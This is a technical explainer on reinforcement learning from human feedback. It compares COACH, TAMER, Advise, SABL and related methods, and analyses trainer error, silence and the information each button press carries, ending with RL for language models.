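TAMER learned the three direct behaviours but not the two that required training in stages. Luring failed because TAMER gives credit only to actions in the last fraction of a second, so praise on arrival could not reinforce the approach. In the alternating task, training with the cylinder partly overwrote what the robot had learned about the ball, and it drifted off course when it should have returned to the ball.

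The researchers set up a simpler case in which TAMER consistently lost a behaviour. They wanted the robot to stay still whenever it saw the ball and to move forward if it saw only the cylinder. They used many rapid presses, which added up to a large reward, to teach it to stay still, and then taught it to move forward. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still, but after the trainer rewarded this with a single press, it moved forward.

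Under TAMER's update, praise for an action can make the agent less likely to repeat it. Suppose that, with both objects in view, the agent predicts approval of 3 for staying and 2.8 for moving. If it stays and the trainer gives +1, which is 2 less than predicted, a step size of 0.2 lowers the prediction for staying to 2.6, below the prediction for moving. This update would be right if the trainer meant that staying deserved only mild approval. But if trainers praise a behaviour less once the learner has mastered it, a small reward means that the learner should carry on. In COACH, positive feedback always strengthens the action it refers to.

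The TurtleBot study shows that COACH can work on a fast robot with noisy input, but it gives little evidence of how well other people would do as trainers. The trainer was a co-author of the paper who deliberately used strategies that suit COACH, such as withdrawing praise as the robot improved. The comparison with TAMER was also qualitative, with no success rates.

### Does COACH really converge?

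The "convergent" in COACH's name refers to a guarantee that the policy will settle at a *local optimum* if the feedback, on average, equals Q or the advantage. At a local optimum, no small change to the policy improves the expected return, but a very different policy might still be better.

The guarantee includes no convergence rate, so it doesn't limit how many presses a trainer might need. Later theory suggests that no good general limit exists. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2021) constructs tasks in which the number of updates grows extremely fast as the discount factor approaches 1, even if the algorithm calculates every gradient exactly and starts from a reasonable policy. These are worst cases, and a typical task may be much easier.

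The guarantee also has a technical gap, because d(s) in the policy gradient theorem gives a visit at step t a weight of γᵗ, while COACH gives every visit the same weight. This does no harm in the corridor if feedback equals the advantage, because each cell has its own θ values and every average update still improves the policy in that cell. It can matter when states share parameters, as they did on the TurtleBot, because an update that improves the policy in one state may make it worse in another. *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (2019) shows that updates without the γᵗ weight may not follow the gradient of any objective and can drive a policy towards the worst possible result. Methods that omit the weight still often work well in practice, for reasons that are not fully understood.

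Shah and colleagues proposed a corrected version, E-COACH, which multiplies each update by γᵗ and uses a trace that never fades within an episode. They proved that, even if the trainer gives the task reward as feedback, E-COACH reaches a local optimum or a *saddle point*, where the slope is zero but the policy could still improve.

To show why the original needs correcting, they describe a task with two options. Going left earns 4 and then 10, and going right earns 10 at once. Going left is better only if γ is above 0.6, but they argue that COACH ignores γ and always goes left. The example assumes a trace that doesn't fade, so it is less damaging than it seems. If γ were 0.5, a designer could also set λ to 0.5, which would make going left worth 9, and the agent would correctly go right. But adjusting λ would not fix the missing weight on states.

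Shah and colleagues also claim that E-COACH works if the trainer gives 1 for each correct action and 0 for each wrong one, which is close to what many people do. But their proof assumes that an agent following the target policy will collect 1s forever, so the guarantee doesn't cover tasks that end. In the corridor, a run ends after four correct steps, so an E-COACH agent with a high discount factor would have the same reason to pace as a Q-learning agent.

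The original COACH's most demanding assumption is that trainers give feedback equal to the advantage. MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge that a person would have to "peer inside" the learner to see its policy to do this. In practice, trainers have to infer the policy from what the learner does.

People can judge a learner's overall ability quite well. In Ho and colleagues' experiment with an improving dog, participants rated the dog's ability after each day, and their ratings correlated with its true ability at 0.95 on average. Their ratings of its improvement since the previous day were much less accurate, with a correlation of 0.44. COACH's guarantee requires much more than a judgment of overall ability. The trainer must also know how much return each action leads to in each state, and give feedback in proportion to how far that return is above or below the learner's average from that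 state, but the TurtleBot's trainer had only three buttons for giving feedback.

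## Can a press be read as evidence about which action is right?

COACH's guarantee depends on trainers giving feedback in the right amounts. *Policy shaping* is less demanding because it uses only the sign of each signal. *Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) introduced the method with an algorithm called Advise, which treats every press as a "right" or "wrong" label for the action the agent has just taken. The agent also learns from a task reward. The labels affect which actions it tries but don't change the reward.

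### From a count to a probability

Suppose the trainer labels an action correctly with probability C, and the agent starts by giving the action a 0.5 chance of being right. The trainer then labels it "right" p times and "wrong" n times. If the action is right, the probability of those labels is proportional to C^p × (1 − C)^n. If it is wrong, C and 1 − C change places. Bayes' rule compares the two, and everything cancels except the difference Δ = p − n:

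P(right) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

With C = 0.8 and Δ = 2, the formula gives 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or 0.94. Ten "right" labels and eight "wrong" ones also give 0.94, although a trainer who contradicts themselves that often is probably not 80 per cent accurate. The formula treats C as fixed, so the disagreement doesn't change it.

When C = 0.5, the labels carry no information, and the probability stays at 0.5. When C is below 0.5, a "right" label counts against the action, so a trainer who is usually wrong can still help if the agent's value of C reflects this.

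This version judges each action separately, so a state can have several right actions. Griffith and colleagues assumed in their experiments that the trainer has one right action in mind, so a label on one action is also evidence about the others. With four actions and C = 0.8, one "right" label raises an action's probability from 0.25 to 0.57. One "wrong" label lowers it to 0.08 and raises each of the other three to 0.31.

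A NeurIPS reviewer objected that counting labels turns them into values. This is true in that Δ is a number attached to an action. But the agent never adds up Δ over a sequence of steps, so it gains nothing from repeating a loop of actions whose feedback is positive overall. Even with the lenient trainer in the corridor, steps left would have a negative Δ, so the agent would have no reason to pace back and forth.

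### Combining the labels with experience

Griffith and colleagues paired Advise with Bayesian Q-learning, which keeps a probability distribution for each Q value instead of a single estimate. The agent draws many samples from these distributions and counts how often each action has the highest value, which gives an estimate of the probability that each action is best. Advise multiplies these probabilities by those from the labels, then rescales the results so they sum to 1.

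Suppose the corridor agent's early experience in cell 2 gives going right a probability of only 0.3, while the trainer's labels give it 0.94. Multiplying the two probabilities for each action gives 0.3 × 0.94 = 0.28 for right and 0.7 × 0.06 = 0.04 for left, so the agent goes right with probability 0.87. If long experience had instead given left a probability of 0.99, the same labels would raise the probability of going right from 0.01 to only about 0.14. The trainer's influence therefore shrinks as the agent's own estimate gets closer to certainty, and the designer doesn't have to set the rate.

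The experiments used small versions of two video games. In Pac-Man, the agent had to eat two food pellets on a five-by-five grid and avoid a ghost. In Frogger, it had to cross a four-by-four grid with two cars and two water hazards. A program gave the feedback, using a list of best actions that a person had prepared, and the researchers varied how often it responded and how often it was right. They compared Advise with three methods that first turn each label into a number:

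- *Action Biasing* adds the number to the Q value when the agent chooses an action.
- *Control Sharing* sometimes lets the feedback alone choose the action.
- *Reward shaping* adds the number to the task reward.

The table shows each method's gain over Bayesian Q-learning without feedback during 300 games, as a share of the maximum possible reward. The first figure is for Pac-Man and the second for Frogger.

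| Feedback | Advise | Action Biasing | Control Sharing | Reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every action, always correct | 0.77 / 0.45 | 0.58 / 0.16 | 0.34 / 0.07 | 0.54 / 0.11 |
| One action in ten, always correct | 0.21 / 0.16 | 0.16 / 0.04 | 0.01 / 0.02 | 0.14 / 0.03 |
| Half of actions, 80% correct | 0.13 / 0.22 | 0.25 / 0.09 | −0.18 / 0.01 | 0.17 / 0.05 |
| Every action, 55% correct | −0.01 / 0.02 | −0.33 / 0.05 | −2.87 / −0.32 | −0.47 / 0.00 |

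Advise scored highest in six of the eight tests. When the labels were barely better than chance, it did about as well as an agent without a trainer, while the other methods did much worse in Pac-Man.

The comparison favoured Advise, because the researchers gave it the true value of C but tuned the other methods for perfect feedback and kept those settings throughout. However, they also showed that tuning is a problem, because a setting that works in one case can fail in another. In Pac-Man, Action Biasing did well with a feedback value of 1,000 when 80 per cent of labels were correct, but with the same value it did much worse than learning without feedback when only 55 per cent were correct. In a larger Frogger game with 33,360 labelled states, the other three methods had almost no effect with their earlier settings, while Advise still helped.

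The simulated trainer also made exactly the kind of random errors that the formula assumes, so these results don't show how well Advise works with human trainers.

### Twenty-six human teachers

Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) tested the method with 26 volunteers in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*. The volunteers first played Pac-Man, then watched recorded games in which Pac-Man paused after each move. They pressed one key for "correct action" and another for "bad action". A Q-learning agent then played 1,000 games using those labels, with C set to 0.7.

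For the last two recordings, the researchers told half of the volunteers that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had made no mistake. They told the other half that it would take silence to mean it could have done better. These recordings were mirror images of two the volunteers had already judged, so everyone labelled the same moves without seeming to repeat themselves. The scores are averages over the 1,000 games:

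| Source of labels | First board | Second board |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated teacher | 444 | 372 |
| People, no instructions about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence means "good" | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence means "bad" | 459 | 410 |

The volunteers did better than the simulated teacher, which surprised the researchers. The simulated teacher knew one winning strategy and marked any departure from it as wrong, including moves that would also have won, whereas people could recognise several good strategies. This is a good reason not to assume that each state has only one right action, and Cederborg and colleagues used the version of the formula that judges actions separately. Griffith and colleagues had avoided the issue by subtracting 10 points for any extra best action, leaving only one.

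The published margins of error, about one point for the volunteers' score of 462 on the first board, are probably too small. They are calculated as if the 30 learning runs from each person's labels were independent samples, but those runs share that person's mistakes. The volunteers also judged recordings rather than a live learner, so they had no chance to adapt to one.

### What does silence mean?

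Cederborg and colleagues' volunteers stayed silent after about 30 per cent of moves. The agent learned better when it counted that silence as "good", even when the labels came from people who had been told silence would mean "bad". But the recorded moves were much better than random play, and marking every one "good" also worked better than marking every one "bad". The benefit may therefore reflect the quality of the recorded moves more than what people meant by staying silent.

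TAMER usually ignores the trainer's silence, and some other systems count it as 0. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Something from Nothing*, point out that a 0 is ambiguous. It is better than −1, so the agent might keep the same action, but worse than +1, so perhaps it should try something else. They argue that the right interpretation of silence depends on the trainer's habits.

In *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (2014), Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm called SABL (Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning). It describes a trainer with three numbers. The trainer misjudges an action with probability ε, stays silent with probability μ₊ after judging an action correct, and stays silent with probability μ₋ after judging it wrong. The probability of silence is then

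After a correct action: (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋

After a wrong action: εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋

Suppose a trainer praises 90 per cent of the actions they think correct, punishes only 10 per cent of those they think wrong, and misjudges 5 per cent of all actions. Then μ₊ is 0.1, μ₋ is 0.9 and ε is 0.05. The trainer stays silent with probability 0.14 after a correct action and 0.86 after a wrong one. If the agent steps left in cell 2 and hears nothing, the probability that left is correct falls from 0.5 to 0.14. A −1 would have lowered it to 0.05, so silence from this trainer is almost as informative as punishment. For a trainer with the opposite habits, the same silence would raise the probability to 0.86. If μ₊ and μ₋ are equal, silence leaves the probability unchanged.

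People differ in these habits. Loftin and colleagues asked volunteers to train a cartoon dog to run towards rats, which appeared every two seconds at one of 12 places around a field. In 125 of 227 sessions, trainers responded to most correct actions but to fewer than half of wrong ones. In 93 sessions they usually responded to both, and they mainly punished in only six.

The researchers had recruited partly from dog-training groups, where rewarding good behaviour and ignoring bad is common advice. *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015) reports that among people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, 85 per cent of sessions with the dog were balanced and 14 per cent mainly used praise. Trainers who mainly punished were rare in both groups, so when silence had a clear meaning, it nearly always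 meant disapproval. In Pac-Man, the opposite reading worked best.

### Learning a trainer's habits

SABL needs to know the trainer's habits in advance. A second version, I-SABL, infers them during training. Once explicit feedback has made the right action clear in some situations, the agent can check whether the trainer tends to be silent after right or wrong actions there, then apply the answer elsewhere. In each situation it chooses the action with the highest value of

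α × (praise − punishment) + β × silences

The first term uses the same count, Δ, as Advise. The weight β is positive if silence tends to follow correct actions and negative if it tends to follow wrong ones. The algorithm alternates between estimating the weights and estimating the best actions until the estimated best actions stop changing.

In the first user study, 71 people completed at least one session with the dog. SABL learned the correct response to all 12 rat positions in 53 per cent of sessions, compared with 17 per cent for a TAMER-like method that ignored silence and 19 per cent for one that counted silence as 0. Because the researchers had set μ₊ equal to μ₋, SABL also ignored silence, so its advantage must have come from how it handled explicit feedback. For example, it counted only the last press after each action, which let trainers correct a slip, while the other methods added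 up all the presses.

The second study is a better test of whether learning from silence helps. Twenty-six people completed a session, nearly all of them with dog-training experience. I-SABL learned the whole task in 50 per cent of sessions and SABL in 23 per cent. I-SABL also needed significantly fewer actions to do so.

Loftin and colleagues counted how many signals this saved only with simulated trainers. The agent had to work out which of 192 possible tasks the trainer had in mind, each a combination of a goal and obstacles to avoid on a 15-by-15 grid:

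| Simulated trainer | Actions, SABL ignoring silence | Actions, I-SABL | Signals, SABL ignoring silence | Signals, I-SABL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praises and punishes | 47 | 44 | 41 | 39 |
| Mainly praises | 153 | 69 | 71 | 54 |
| Mainly punishes | 191 | 76 | 37 | 15 |

Using silence as evidence more than halved the number of actions needed with the trainer who mainly praised and the one who mainly punished. It clearly reduced the number of signals only for the trainer who mainly punished, and few people train that way. For the trainer who mainly praised, the number of signals fell by 24 per cent, which could be due to chance. Misreading silence was far worse than ignoring it, because SABL failed to learn the task in most runs when it expected a punishing trainer and got a praising one, or the reverse.

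### Mistakes that follow a pattern

Advise and SABL both assume that each label has the same, independent chance of being wrong. People can be quite accurate on average. Loftin and colleagues estimated that 8.5 per cent of the volunteers' explicit signals were wrong, and 3.4 per cent of those from one Mechanical Turk group. But it was obvious which way the dog should run, and an average error rate doesn't show whether the errors cluster.

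Cederborg and colleagues acknowledge that someone who misjudges a move once is likely to misjudge it again. Suppose C is 0.7 and a trainer wrongly believes a move is good. After ten "right" labels, the formula gives that move a probability of 0.9998, although all ten come from one mistaken belief.

Accuracy can also vary between situations. *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback* (Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz, 2020) gives the example of a trainer who doesn't know how far a robot arm can bend. This trainer may give accurate feedback in most positions but inaccurate feedback near the joint limits, so no single value of C describes the trainer.

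Policy-dependent feedback causes a further problem because Δ gives old feedback as much weight as new. If a trainer praises a beginner's clumsy step five times, they must later punish it five times to return Δ to zero. SABL has more trouble when a trainer stops praising an action the agent has mastered. With the praising trainer above, three signals of praise raise the estimated probability that an action is correct to almost 1. Five silent visits would then reduce it to about 0.44, because the algorithm still treats silence as evidence of disapproval. I-SABL can learn a trainer's habits, but it assumes that they stay the same throughout the session. In the first user study, trainers kept the same strategy in both halves of about 85 per cent of sessions, though one described deliberately rewarding correct responses only at random once the dog had improved.

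### Trusting the trainer too much

The designer of an Advise agent has to choose a value for C without knowing how accurate the trainer will be. Griffith and colleagues tested values of 0.55, 0.8 and 1 with a simulated trainer who labelled half of the actions and was right 80 per cent of the time. With C set to 0.55, the agent wasted most of the feedback. Surprisingly, it learned faster in both games with C set to 1 than with the true value of 0.8.

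They warned that this would not hold in general, especially when feedback is rare. If C is set to 0.99, a single mistaken label in a state with two actions gives the wrong action a probability of 0.99. Unless the agent's own experience favours the right action, it will try that action only about once in 100 visits, so it has little chance of discovering the mistake. With C at 0.8, it would try the right action once in five visits. Frequent feedback reduces the danger because later labels usually cancel the mistaken one.

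An alternative is to estimate C during training. Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez (2021) did this in *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* by comparing each trainer's labels with what the agent had learned from the task reward. They simulated eight trainers with accuracies from 0.2 to 0.9, each labelling a fifth of the actions. The estimates approached the true values, and the agent learned faster than with C fixed at 0.8 for every trainer. In separate tests, a trainer who was right 20 per cent of the time was about as useful as one who was right 80 per cent of the time.

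This requires a task reward. Without one, a trainer who is usually wrong about one task is indistinguishable from a trainer who is usually right about the opposite task. SABL works without a task reward only because it assumes that most explicit feedback is correct.

Kessler Faulkner and colleagues also used the task reward as a check, but on individual labels. Their filter, REPaIR, records the highest total reward of any episode in which a given label followed a given action. If the trainer called an action wrong but it occurred in one of the best episodes, the filter reverses the label. It discards labels when the evidence is unclear. In a simulated sorting task where feedback was correct in only 40 per cent of states, policy shaping with the filter beat ordinary policy shaping at all ten values of C. With perfect feedback, it did better at six of the ten values and worse at three. In a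 test on a real robot, with a camera system giving the feedback, the filter's advantage was not statistically significant after five runs per method.

Researchers still often test such methods with simulated advisers whose accuracy never changes. *Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding*, a 2026 paper, uses one adviser who is always right and another who is right 90 per cent of the time. *Conservative Bias in Multi-Teacher Learning* (Mesto and Cruz, 2025) varied the accuracy of several simulated teachers and found that the system failed badly when accuracy fell below about 60 per cent. The volunteers who trained Loftin and colleagues' dog were right much more often than that, but their task had an obvious right answer.

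## Why does learning from human feedback converge slowly?

Even a trainer who never makes a mistake can take a long time to teach an agent. That time can be measured in the agent's steps, the trainer's signals or the hours the trainer spends watching, and a method can be fast by one measure and slow by another.

Cobot's users gave feedback on only about one in 20 of its actions. The TurtleBot that MacGlashan and colleagues trained took up to 3,600 steps in a two-minute session, too many for a person to evaluate individually. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* points out that one comparison-based method needs only hundreds or thousands of human judgments, but millions of agent steps. Learning time also depends on how good the agent has to become. The Tetris agents that Knox and Stone trained with TAMER learned within three games, but levelled off far below the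 best programs.

The corridor shows how far the counts can diverge. Suppose the trainer praises only arrival at the goal, and the agent uses one-step Q-learning, which carries the praise back one cell per run. The agent wanders at random only until it reaches a cell where it already knows the way, so the first four runs take 20, 13, 8 and 5 steps on average. It learns the route from four presses and 46 steps. Another trainer might instead answer the agent's first move in each cell. That also takes four presses, but a TAMER agent then knows the route after about 7.5 steps. The table gives the same calculation for a corridor of 50 cells, with 0.8 seconds per step:

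| Corridor and trainer | Presses | Agent steps | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cells, praise at the goal | 4 | 46 | 37 seconds |
| 5 cells, first move in each cell answered | 4 | 7.5 | 6 seconds |
| 50 cells, praise at the goal | 49 | 42,826 | 9.5 hours |
| 50 cells, first move in each cell answered | 49 | 97.5 | 78 seconds |

Both trainers in the long corridor press a key 49 times, but one finishes in a little over a minute and the other has to wait more than nine hours.

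### How much information a press carries

A *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely. A press of +1 or −1 therefore carries at most one bit. If the trainer presses the wrong key with probability e, the maximum falls to

1 + e log₂ e + (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

For a trainer who is wrong one time in five, this is about 0.28 bits.

In a maze of 30 squares with four possible moves in each, picking one move out of four takes two bits, so a complete policy takes 60 bits if nothing the agent learns in one square helps it in another. Whatever algorithm it uses, an agent that learns only from button presses then needs at least 60 error-free presses, or about 216 from a trainer who errs one time in five.

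An agent can come close to it by trying moves in each square until one earns praise or three have been punished, which leaves only the fourth. This takes 2.25 presses per square on average, or about 68 for the maze. With twenty actions, the same method takes about 10.5 presses per square, although identifying the right action takes only 4.3 bits. The first action the agent tries has a 95 per cent chance of being wrong, so the agent expects a −1, and the press provides only 0.29 bits on average. A press provides the same amount when the agent is already 95 per cent sure that its action is right.

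The 60-bit figure depends on what the agent knows beforehand. Suppose it has a map of the maze and knows that the trainer wants it to take the shortest route to one square. There are only 30 possible goals, so identifying the right one takes 4.9 bits, and five perfect presses could in principle be enough. Similarly, Loftin and colleagues' simulated agent had to identify one of 192 possible tasks, which takes 7.6 bits. It needed about 40 signals from a trainer who both praised and punished, about five times the minimum, but choosing one of four moves separately in each of the grid's 225 squares would have taken 450 bits. Better generalisation can greatly reduce the information an agent needs, although it can't increase the information in each press.

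A trainer who isn't watching closely provides less information still. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, analysed this problem for people who compare two pieces of behaviour. In the simplest version of the model, a person picks the better one with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−βδ))

where δ is the true difference in value and β measures how much attention the person brings to it. An even split of answers may mean that the two are equally good, or that nobody noticed the difference. Finding out which is better with at most a 5 per cent chance of error takes at least 3.24/(β²δ²) answers. If δ is 1, that means four answers when β is 1, but about 324 when β is 0.1.

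Choosing questions more cleverly helps only if it also raises β. The same algebra would apply to a trainer choosing between two keys, although Xing did not study praise. The evidence for the model from real people is indirect. Votes on chatbot answers were inconsistent in ways that uneven attention would produce, but Xing acknowledges that pooling votes from many people on many questions could produce the same inconsistencies.

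### Praise that comes only at the end

The Q-learning agent took 42,826 steps in the long corridor mostly because of its algorithm. An agent that remembers where each move led can plan the whole route once it has reached the goal, as VI-TAMER does with its map. It then needs one press and about 2,450 steps, nearly all of them random wandering. It would reach the goal within 146 steps if it always chose an untried move and, when its current cell had none left, headed for the nearest cell that had one.

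These remedies work because the corridor has only 50 cells. No agent can try every possibility in Tetris, so an agent that waits for praise at the end needs a way to generalise from the few runs it completes.

A trainer who can't respond to single moves could score each run instead. Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020) studied how an agent can learn from such scores in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, assuming that each score is the sum of hidden rewards for the individual steps, plus noise. Suppose the direct route through the corridor scores 4, and a run with one extra bump against the wall of cell 1 scores 3.5. Ignoring noise, the bump is worth −0.5. With more runs, the agent can estimate the hidden rewards together by *least squares*, choosing the values that best fit all the scores. In the 30-square maze, it would have to estimate 120 values, one for each move in each square.

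Efroni and colleagues proved that the total reward their algorithms lose, compared with the best policy, grows roughly with the square root of the number of runs, so halving the average loss per run takes about four times as many runs. They contrast this with a plain policy gradient, which gets the same scores but uses them differently, reinforcing every action in a run in proportion to the run's score. When exploration is difficult, the number of runs this method needs can grow exponentially with the length of a run.

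But in some tasks, no algorithm can learn efficiently from only a score at the end. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, constructed a two-step task in which the agent already knows where each action leads and the reward depends on d features of the situation. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with d if the agent gets only a total score, but existing algorithms need a number that grows only with d² if it gets a reward after each step.

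This is a worst case, and Chen and colleagues also give an algorithm that learns efficiently from final scores in a broad class of tasks. Its guarantee requires the agent to fit its reward and value estimates jointly. An agent that first fits a reward model and then plans with it may keep repeating runs that never reveal the model's mistake.

A construction in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) illustrates how little a learner can find out about each action from one label for a whole run. Every step has a better and a worse action, and the learner gets one all-or-nothing label for each recorded run. The chance of a good label equals the run's average reward per step. Suppose a run has ten steps, and the better action is worth 0.6 and the worse one 0.4. Changing one action then changes the chance of a good label by two percentage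 points. If the recorded actions are random, detecting that difference at two standard errors takes about 10,000 labelled runs. If a trainer labelled every step with the same reliability, 100 runs would be enough, which would take 1,000 labels instead of 10,000.

### A policy that changes a little at a time

A COACH agent is slow even when the trainer answers every action correctly and at once, because each press changes its policy only slightly.

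Take a state with two actions and the learning rate of 0.05 that MacGlashan and colleagues used in their simulations. Let p be the probability of choosing the right action, and let d be the difference between the two preferences, θ_right − θ_wrong. Praise for the right action raises d by 2 × 0.05 × (1 − p). Punishment for the wrong action raises it by 2 × 0.05 × p. Weighted by how often each happens, the average increase per visit is

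4 × 0.05 × p(1 − p)

This is largest when the agent tosses a coin and shrinks towards 0 as p approaches 1. If d rose by exactly this average on each visit, the number of visits needed from a coin toss would be approximately

(d + sinh d) / (2 × 0.05)

where d = ln(p / (1 − p)) and sinh d = (e^d − e^(−d)) / 2.

The last column of the table shows a different update rule, from a variant of COACH that MacGlashan and colleagues used on the TurtleBot. This rule changes the preferences directly instead of following the slope of the policy, so each correct press in the two-action example would raise d by the full 0.05.

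| Probability of the right action | Answered visits, policy gradient | Answered visits, direct change |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 66 | 44 |
| 95% | 124 | 59 |
| 99% | 541 | 92 |
| 99.9% | 5,064 | 138 |

At 95 per cent, 19 presses out of 20 are praise, and each raises d by only 0.005. The one punishment raises it by 0.095, as much as all 19 together. As the agent improves, it makes fewer mistakes for the trainer to punish, and praise has less effect.

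A larger learning rate would speed this up. At 0.5, the agent would need about 54 visits to reach 99 per cent, but each mistaken press would have ten times the effect. A trainer who is wrong one time in five reduces the average update to 0.6 of its size, so at the original rate the agent needs about 207 visits to reach 95 per cent instead of 124.

Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) proved in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* that the slow finish is a general property of the method. After t updates, the gap between the agent's expected return and the best possible return is roughly proportional to 1/t, and it can't shrink faster than that in the long run. Cutting the remaining gap to a tenth therefore takes about ten times as many updates. These results assume that the agent has a table entry for every state and action, knows the exact gradient and has some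 chance of starting in any state. A COACH agent has to estimate the gradient from a person's presses, which is harder.

The starting policy can matter more than the general convergence rate. Mei and colleagues give an example with three actions that have rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1. An agent that initially chose them with probabilities 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94 was close to the best policy after 100 updates. When the first two probabilities were swapped, the agent first moved towards the second-best action and took more than 7,000 updates to move away from it. At the start, both good actions are much better than what the agent usually does, so the more frequent one gets most of the reinforcement. Once the agent nearly always picks that one, switching to the best action would increase its reward by only 0.1.

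One remedy is *entropy regularisation*, a bonus for keeping the policy random. Mei and colleagues proved that the gap then shrinks exponentially, but the agent converges to a compromise between earning reward and staying random. In their example, an agent with a bonus of strength 0.1 would end up choosing the best action only about 73 per cent of the time. A designer can reduce the bonus later, but their theory only partly covers this.

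Small steps slow learning the most when rewards are also delayed. Li and colleagues constructed tasks with a long chain of states that softmax policy gradients learn slowly. Each state in the chain takes at least roughly the 1.5th power of the time needed to learn the state two places before it. If one state took 100 updates, the states two, four and six places later would take at least about 1,000, 31,600 and 5.6 million.

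Li and colleagues contrast this with natural policy gradients, which rescale each update according to how strongly it changes the policy. The known bounds for these methods don't grow with the number of states, so the explosion comes from the algorithm. A trainer who judges every action directly can also prevent it, because the agent can then learn what to do in each state without first learning another.

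### Actions that get no answer

Trainers don't respond to many of the agent's actions. If a COACH trainer responds to a random fraction q of actions and the agent ignores silence, the agent needs 1/q times as many steps but the same number of responses. At Cobot's rate of about one response per 20 actions, the two-action example, which needs 124 visits with a response, would take nearly 2,500 visits in total.

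MacGlashan and colleagues thought such gaps slowed learning but didn't make the agent learn the wrong thing. Their eligibility traces help by letting one press affect many steps. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* also stores each press with the steps that led up to it, so the agent can train on it repeatedly. This replay lets the agent learn more from each press, but it doesn't add any information.

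The 1/q rule fails if silence isn't random. Suppose one COACH trainer only praises right actions and another only punishes wrong ones. Both give the agent half the average push per visit, so it needs twice as many visits as with a trainer who answers everything. But the two trainers do very different amounts of work:

| Trainer | Visits to reach 95% | Presses to reach 95% | Presses to reach 99% |
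|---|---|---|---|
| Praises and punishes | 124 | 124 | 541 |
| Only praises | 248 | 209 | 1,026 |
| Only punishes | 248 | 39 | 56 |

A trainer who only praises spends most of the session confirming what the agent already does. Loftin and colleagues found that many people train mainly by praise and hardly anyone trains mainly by punishment. An agent that accounted for its trainer's habits could treat a praising trainer's silence as a −1, as SABL does, and so learn from every visit to a state.

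No such trick helps if the trainer stays silent because they don't know the answer. A trainer might respond to nine moves in ten but never comment on the one difficult junction in a maze. The agent would then learn everything else at nearly full speed but never learn the junction, however long the session lasted. Even if each press landed on a random square of the 30-square maze, it would take about 120 presses on average to cover every square.

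### Blurred credit and changing standards

In a fast task, the agent also has to guess which step a press refers to. Suppose each of the last three moves was equally likely to be right or wrong, and the trainer correctly judges one of them, but the agent can't tell which. The press then carries about 0.31 bits instead of 1. That is almost as large a loss of information as when the trainer errs one time in five. With both problems, a press carries only 0.09 bits, and the 60 bits for the maze would take about 660 presses.

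The agent can recover some of this by acting more slowly or by repeating the same action for several steps, so that it doesn't matter which step the trainer meant. The longer actions that Knox and his colleagues introduced for Nexi had this advantage. Training then needs fewer presses but takes more of the trainer's time, because the agent makes fewer decisions per minute.

Presses also go out of date if the trainer's standards rise as the agent improves. Suppose a trainer has praised a clumsy move until the agent's prediction for it is about +1, and now wants something better. Bringing the prediction below 0 takes four presses of −1 with a step size of 0.2, and 69 with a step size of 0.01.

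The smaller step size, however, averages out mistakes much better. If the trainer errs one time in five when praising a good move, the average press is 0.6. The prediction fluctuates around that value with a standard deviation of 0.27 when the step size is 0.2, and 0.06 when it is 0.01. A designer who doesn't know whether a −1 is a slip or a new standard has to compromise between a large step size and a small one. COACH avoids part of this problem if feedback measures improvement.

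### Why a few bits can be enough

People who train language models have recently raised the argument about information again. In one kind of reinforcement learning, the model writes an answer and gets a single score, often just whether its solution to a maths problem is correct. A program usually supplies the score, but a person's thumbs-up would carry no more information.

Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) argues that policy gradient methods learn roughly one bit per answer, regardless of model size. Each update is a direction multiplied by a number. The direction depends only on what the model wrote, so all the update's information about the reward is in the number. COACH's updates have the same structure, with the trainer's button press as the number. The TurtleBot's trainer had three buttons, so each press could carry at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits.

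If the argument is right, the model shouldn't need much room to store what it learns. Thinking Machines trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 10,000 maths problems, with 32 answers to each, which gives at most 320,000 bits. Training only a small add-on with about 3 million parameters worked as well as training the full model. This result fits the argument, but it doesn't measure how many bits the model absorbed.

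One bit per answer is the maximum, and *bits per sample*, a post on the efficiency of reinforcement learning, points out that the actual figure is much lower for most of training. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts gets about 0.011 bits per attempt, and one that never solves it gets none. Thinking Machines adds that the limit may apply only to policy gradients. An agent that also learned to predict what happens after its actions could get much more information from each episode, just as the corridor agent with a map needed only one press.

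In pretraining, by contrast, a language model learns from every *token*, a word or part of a word. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that GPT-4 had about three bits of storage for each token it trained on. One bit of feedback for an answer thousands of tokens long is very little by comparison. Yet reinforcement learning can noticeably improve a language model in as few as ten updates, according to *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026). The essay speculates that this is because most of the information in pretraining is irrelevant to the task, whereas a score is entirely about the task, and because the model starts out so capable that a small change is enough. It accepts that reinforcement learning could not teach a model language from scratch, because that would take far too many bits.

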